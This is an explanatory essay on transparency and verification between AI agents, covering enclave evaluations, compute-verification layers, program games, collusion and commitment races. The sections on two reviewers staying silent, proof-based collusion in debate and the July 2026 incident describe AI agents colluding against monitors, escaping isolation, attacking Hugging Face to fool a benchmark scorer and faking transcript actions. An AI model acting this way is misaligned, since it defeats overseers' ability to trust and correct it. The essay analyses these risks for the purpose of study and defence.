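*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by the nonprofit OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic provided the model, and the institute provided the questions.

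1. Each side published a made-up version of its asset with the same format as the real one.
2. A researcher used the made-up versions to write the test program.
3. Both organizations read the program and signed their approval.
4. They checked an attestation report from the enclave and sent it their encrypted assets.
5. The enclave ran the program, sent the result to the researcher and shut down, deleting what remained.

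The third step matters as much as the enclave, because even a genuine enclave would deliver the weights to the researcher if the approved program copied them into its output.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the assets, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds (about 4%). Participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run. They also found the technical detail excessive and wanted something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser. AI agents might read the code faster than people, but they would still have to understand what it could reveal.

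The trial involved no real secrets, since the model was GPT-2, which is public, and the data consisted of five rows from a public biology dataset. The researcher could see the model's full architecture. Both sides also had to trust the operators of the attestation service, Microsoft and NVIDIA. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial hadn't shown two organizations protecting actual confidential assets from each other.

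*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports a 2026 trial in which outside evaluators tested one of Google's Gemini Flash-Lite models without seeing its weights, while Google couldn't see their questions. According to OpenMined, the evaluators were the research institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, and their questions were unreleased. The trial's enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators depended on hardware protections against the company whose model they were testing.

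In both trials, people chose the question and the enclave ran a fixed program once. Alice and Bob could use the same method to check whether Bob's agent behaves acceptably on Alice's secret test cases. They would still need evidence that the tested agent is the one making the deal, and that Bob has no other agents.

### Proving that there is no other copy

Bob can prove that a program exists just by showing it, but he has to account for every place a second copy could be to prove that he doesn't have one.

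Suppose Alice thinks there is a 20% chance that Bob has a hidden copy. If she searches in a way that would find a copy half the time and finds nothing, that chance falls only to about 11%. If her search would find a copy 90% of the time, it falls to about 2.4%. Finding a copy would prove that one exists, but an imperfect search that finds nothing always leaves some chance that Bob has one. Alice may also overestimate how good her search is, because Bob can choose a hiding place after learning how she plans to look.

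Negotiators have thought about this problem most carefully in proposals for agreements between states. Baker and colleagues divide the task into declared and undeclared computing. For declared computing, inspectors check that the models and outputs came from the stated process and have the required properties. For undeclared computing, they check that known data centers have no unexplained activity and that nobody has secret data centers or large scattered collections of chips.

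Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logged activity that doesn't match the declared work | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
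| Power meters and other sensors | Declared work that can't be reproduced, or computing that nobody declared | Technical problems remain unsolved, and analysis needs trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programs | Any violation that staff know about | Everyone involved may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in their accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Violations that the other state won't help to reveal | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

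If each layer independently had an even chance of finding a hidden data center, all six would miss it only about 1.6% of the time. A state would have a much better chance of hiding one if it found a trick that defeated several layers at once. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress. The last three need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. A refusal to cooperate can count as evidence of a violation, as it does in nuclear inspections.

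Most of this evidence would be too coarse for Alice. The proposal covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. If sensors can measure a data center's total computing to within 5%, 500 chips in a center of 10,000 could be doing undeclared work. At full speed, those 500 could train a model the size of Bob's in a little over three months. Running a hidden copy takes far fewer chips.

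The layers that rely on people may also work less well against AI agents. A secret data center needs builders, operators and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it, but an agent that copies itself to a rented server may need no human accomplice.

### Transparency against security

The more thoroughly inspectors search, the more they learn that is unrelated to the agreement. For example, to show that a military data center isn't running a forbidden model, a state may have to reveal what the center is running. In the 2025 report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some agreements.

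Harack and colleagues propose combining monitoring hardware with something like the watchdog. States would install narrow-purpose verification devices in data centers and build a separate data center, checked by both sides, to run privacy-preserving computations that determine whether the rules were followed. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules for computing in data centers, but could after five years of serious effort. They are much less optimistic about AI-enabled weapons, because these move around and states are especially reluctant to let others inspect them.

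These judgments allow for some unfavorable developments. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may greatly increase what a given amount of computing can do. Both developments would make small undeclared sites more important.

They consider agreements to pool resources already verifiable, because shared institutions normally give their members enough information to show that nobody is misusing the pool. A jointly built successor has the same advantage, since both agents can see what it controls, although neither can see what the other kept back. Alice can limit the damage by making deals that depend only on assets the successor holds. If the successor controls the only account from which anyone can make a payment, a hidden copy of Bob's agent can't spend the money.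 A promise not to compete may involve no such asset, in which case a hidden copy can still break it.

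## Harms that transparency between agents can cause

An agreement between Alice's agent and Bob's agent can harm someone else. In the story behind the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police question two suspects separately and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. Cooperating means staying silent, but the police want the suspects to defect. If each suspect could verify that the other would stay silent, they would both gain and the police would learn nothing.

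Transparency can also harm the agents themselves, because a counterparty can use what it reads to exploit or threaten them.

### Two AI systems that check each other

Suppose a company has two AI systems write software and review each other's work. Each has made a mistake that it would rather hide. Both start with 2 points. A system gains 1 point if it reports the other's mistake and loses 3 if its own mistake is reported by the other.

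| | Second system stays silent | Second system reports |
|---|---|---|
| **First system stays silent** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **First system reports** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

These are the standard payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If neither system can predict the other, both report, and the company finds out about both mistakes. If they can read each other's code and both run DUPOC, with silence as the cooperative action, each proves that the other will stay silent. Both then stay silent, and the company finds out about neither mistake. A system that switched to reporting would prompt the other to report too, and its score would fall from 2 to 0.

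The company could offer a larger reward for reports. At a reward of 3, the systems do equally well whether they both report or both stay silent, so they no longer gain by colluding. But at any higher reward, they would gain by making mistakes on purpose for each other to report. The company could instead audit some of the work itself and fine both systems for mistakes that neither reported. If it audits 10% of the work, the fine has to be above 20 to make mutual silence worse for the systems than mutual reporting. The auditors also have to be able to find the mistakes without the systems' help.

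Duclaux and colleagues define collusion as coordination on an outcome that suits the agents' own preferences but defeats the purpose of the protocol. One protocol at risk is debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a judge and each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Another is the use of one AI to oversee another after deployment.

Some collusion doesn't depend on transparency. If two AI systems both want faulty software to ship, neither is tempted to report it, so they don't need to check each other. Transparency matters when the systems have different goals, a difference that overseers might otherwise count on to keep them honest.

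### Collusion by proof

An online essay, *Proof of Collusion*, describes how very advanced AIs might collude despite having different goals.

1. The AIs negotiate terms, for example that neither will point out the other's worst errors in a debate.
2. Each analyzes its own neural network and writes a formal proof that it will keep the agreement. The proof would probably be enormous.
3. Each converts its proof into a probabilistically checkable form. A reader can then detect a false proof with high confidence by looking at a few randomly chosen bits.
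4. Each adds cryptography that lets the other check the proof without learning anything else about its design.

The AIs could then put on a convincing debate for the judge while keeping to the agreement. The author warns that the arguments "aren't watertight". The second step is the furthest from current technology, since today's verifiers can prove only narrow facts about networks much smaller than a leading language model. An AI might also rewrite itself to be easier to analyze and hide a backdoor while doing so. To address this, the author suggests letting the other AI retrain it through an encrypted procedure, but this is even more speculative.

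In a reply, Nisan Stiennon points out that a proof about a program doesn't show that the program will act. Stiennon thinks secure hardware, audits of chip factories and proofs about chip designs could together show this. Providing this evidence would be difficult for systems under human oversight, because the overseers control the machines and can refuse to supply it.

Another commenter expects these methods to arrive only after the most dangerous period of AI development. The commenter argues that AI safety would also become much easier if people could verify large networks. Overseers could look for the same proof the systems rely on, that a system will stay silent, and shut the systems down if they found it. But the systems may have better tools than their overseers. They could also give each other proofs that the overseers would have to find on their own.

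Duclaux and colleagues propose that designers control what agents can learn about each other. In their experiments, full cooperation became an equilibrium only above a certain level of transparency. Their theorem on undetectable deviations implies that mutual silence is not a pure equilibrium if either system has a version that reports mistakes but looks the same to the other system. An overseer could therefore train several versions of each system, some of which report mistakes, and keep secret which version is running.

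### The Hugging Face incident

Keeping agents apart can be hard. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into software through a specified weakness. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another, but some tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents looking for a way to cheat found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages.

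*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a report on what happened next, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

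Duclaux and colleagues cite the incident because the agents cooperated even when it seemed against their individual interests. Some ended their own runs to get information for the others.

The agents may have sacrificed less than it appears, and an agent with nothing to lose isn't in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left. One recruiter argued that its target had no score to lose, because the target had already seen its answer in a way the agents believed would disqualify it.

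Wijk and colleagues report that the agents joined the attack because they thought the research would be widely useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Neither motive requires checking another agent's program. The incident is therefore evidence that AI agents can coordinate on a large scale, but not that they can verify each other.

It also bears on both proposed defenses. The first, limiting what agents learn about each other, requires closing every channel between them, and here the channel was a tool for installing software. The second, giving overseers the same view as the agents, requires records that overseers can trust. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained actions that the agents had faked, although the investigators saw only small-scale tests of such faking.

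There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, do much of the analysis. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them admitting that they might not have noticed if the model had lied.

### How a readable agent can lose

A counterparty that can read an agent can also search it for weaknesses. For example, if Bob can read that Alice's program is the ten-character CUPOD described by Critch and colleagues, he knows he can safely submit DefectBot.

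Bargaining creates a similar problem even if nobody cheats. Suppose Alice's agent wants to buy a machine from Bob's agent. The machine is worth either $600 or $1,000 to Alice, with equal probability, and only her agent knows which. Supplying it costs Bob nothing.

- If Alice's agent can't prove what the machine is worth to her, Bob does best by charging $600. He then always sells, whereas at $1,000 he would sell only half the time and average $500. Alice gains $400 when the machine is worth $1,000 to her.
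- If her agent can prove the value, Bob may assume that any buyer who offers no proof values the machine at $1,000. He then charges $600 with proof of the lower value and $1,000 otherwise. Alice never gains anything.

The second case is an equilibrium because Alice can't do better by changing what she reveals. If she keeps quiet, Bob treats her silence as a sign of the higher value. In another equilibrium, nobody reveals anything and the price stays at $600. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds the same pattern in a general model, where a party that can disclose hard evidence is worse off in some equilibria than if it had none. Having the option to simulate an opponent can also leave an agent worse off in some games.

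### Disclosure on agreed conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton study a way for agents to reveal private information without becoming exploitable. Their main example is a dispute over territory. The numbers below are illustrative.

Country A offers Country B a share of a territory worth 100. If B refuses, they fight a war that costs each side 10. B has an 80% chance of winning if its army is strong and a 40% chance if it is weak, so war is worth 70 to a strong B and 30 to a weak one. A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is strong.

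If A offers 70, B always accepts and A keeps 30. If A offers 30, a weak B accepts and a strong B fights, which gives A 58 on average. A therefore offers 30, which creates a 20% chance of war.

A strong B could avoid the war by letting A's inspectors see its army, but the inspectors would also learn which of two sites is B's weak point. In a sneak attack, A gains 5 and B loses 15 if A hits the weak site, but A loses 8 if it hits the other one. A would attack if it knew which site was weak but not if it had to guess, so B keeps the inspectors out.

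| What happens when B is strong | Country A gets | Country B gets |
|---|---|---|
| B reveals nothing, and they fight | 10 | 70 |
| B reveals everything, A offers 70 and then attacks the weak point | 35 | 55 |
| B reveals everything under an agreement that gives it 80 and forbids the attack | 20 | 80 |

The last row needs conditional disclosure, which works as follows:

1. Each country adopts a binding rule that can read the other's rule.
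2. If both have adopted the agreed rules, B admits the inspectors. A's rule then makes it offer 80 to a strong B or 30 to a weak one, and stops it from attacking the weak point.
3. If one country has adopted a different rule, the other reveals nothing to it and punishes it.

With this agreement, A averages 60 instead of 58, a strong B gets 80 instead of 70, a weak B still gets 30, and there is no war.

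DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such rules. The players can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each of them, whatever its private information, at least what it could secure while the others punish it. The punishers may share secrets with each other but must hide them from the player they are punishing, who might otherwise use them to escape. Earlier rules that disclosed information to everyone left the punishers exploitable.

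The theorem assumes that players can't disclose false information, start with the same beliefs about what is likely, can all use a trusted source of random numbers, and are bound by their rules. A can't forget where the weak point is, so its rule must hold as long as the site remains vulnerable. B must also be able to show its rule without revealing the secret the rule protects.

The rules in the theorem recognize only the exact rules they expect, much like CliqueBot. DiGiovanni and Clifton also build more flexible programs, based on GroundedFairBot, that reach approximate equilibria. They present their results as an upper limit on cooperation and say that current systems lack the necessary abilities. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that requiring agents to reveal their source code may be impractical and that agents may implement their commitments in incompatible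 ways.

### Threats and commitment races

Conditional disclosure relies on a threat, since each rule punishes a country that adopts a different rule. The theorem also allows many divisions of the territory, so each country would like to be the first to bind itself to a rule that accepts only its favorite division.

The game of chicken, in which each driver wants the other to swerve, shows why moving first is valuable.

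| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Alice goes straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Leskelä gives the standard example of a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel. If Bob's agent can see that Alice's will go straight whatever happens, its best response is to swerve and accept a payoff of 1. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before the other does, and to avoid reading the other's program until it has committed. This is called a commitment race. If both agents commit without looking, in one equilibrium each goes straight half the time, so they crash in a quarter of games and average 1.5 each.

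Agents can avoid this if they read each other's programs before either commits to an action. If both submit a program that swerves when the other's code is identical and goes straight otherwise, both swerve and each gets 2. If one agent submits a different program, it gets at most 1. This works in a program game because both players submit their programs at the same time. In a real negotiation, one agent may already have committed by the time the other reads its code.

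Threats depend on timing in the same way. Suppose Bob's agent can make Alice lose 50 by losing 5 itself. If it sees that her agent pays any demand below 50, it can demand 49. If it sees that her agent never pays, it has no reason to make a threat, because carrying it out would only lose it 5. But if it committed to the threat before reading her agent's program, her agent's refusal may come too late to prevent the harm.

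Leskelä thinks promises are easier to verify than threats. Her example is a kidnapper, who can't hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. She also suggests that an arbitrator who verifies commitments could refuse to verify extortionate ones. These protections are weaker if agents routinely read each other's code, because the target's agent may then discover the threat without agreeing to verify anything.

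A credible threat is also dangerous if something triggers it by mistake. Leskelä notes that under nuclear deterrence, unforeseen details such as unusual weather have nearly caused mistaken launches. Automatic retaliation is a convincing threat because nobody can be persuaded to call it off, but that also makes it harder to stop after a false alarm.

### How well supported each claim is

The arguments for and against transparency rest on similar kinds of evidence.

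| Claim | Support | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that read each other can cooperate, or collude, in a Prisoner's Dilemma | Theorem | Assumes that the code on display is complete and will act |
| Conditional disclosure can prevent a war caused by private information | Theorem | Assumes that disclosures are true and commitments are binding |
| Being able to disclose information can leave an agent worse off | Theorem | Applies to some equilibria, and others may be harmless |
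| More transparency leads to more collusion | Toy experiments | Cover one game and a small library of simple programs |
| Advanced AIs will use proofs to collude | Conjecture | Requires proofs about very large networks |
| AI agents will race to make commitments | Conjecture based on simple games | Depends on whether agents can read each other before committing |
| Transparency will reduce conflict between AIs overall | Conjecture | Nobody has measured the benefits and harms together |

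The theorem in the first row implies that if two DUPOCs can cooperate when they trade, they can also cooperate to hide each other's mistakes. Anyone who takes the theorem as a reason for optimism about conflict should take collusion equally seriously. The theorems show only that certain outcomes are possible, so they can't establish whether transparency does more good than harm.

In the near future, collusion between copies of one company's model may be easier to achieve than agreements between rival agents. The copies may already know that they share the same weights, and they run on machines with many possible channels between them, while agents with different owners have to establish much more from scratch. But a company can change what its own agents see and which versions it runs, and there may be no one with that power over rival agents.

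Agents that negotiate for different owners can benefit from more transparency, especially if they can reveal secrets conditionally and read each other before committing, but agents that check each other should know less about whether the other will report them. These aims conflict when the same model does both jobs. If Bob publishes his model's weights so that Alice can examine them, an agent that checks that model may be able to read them too.
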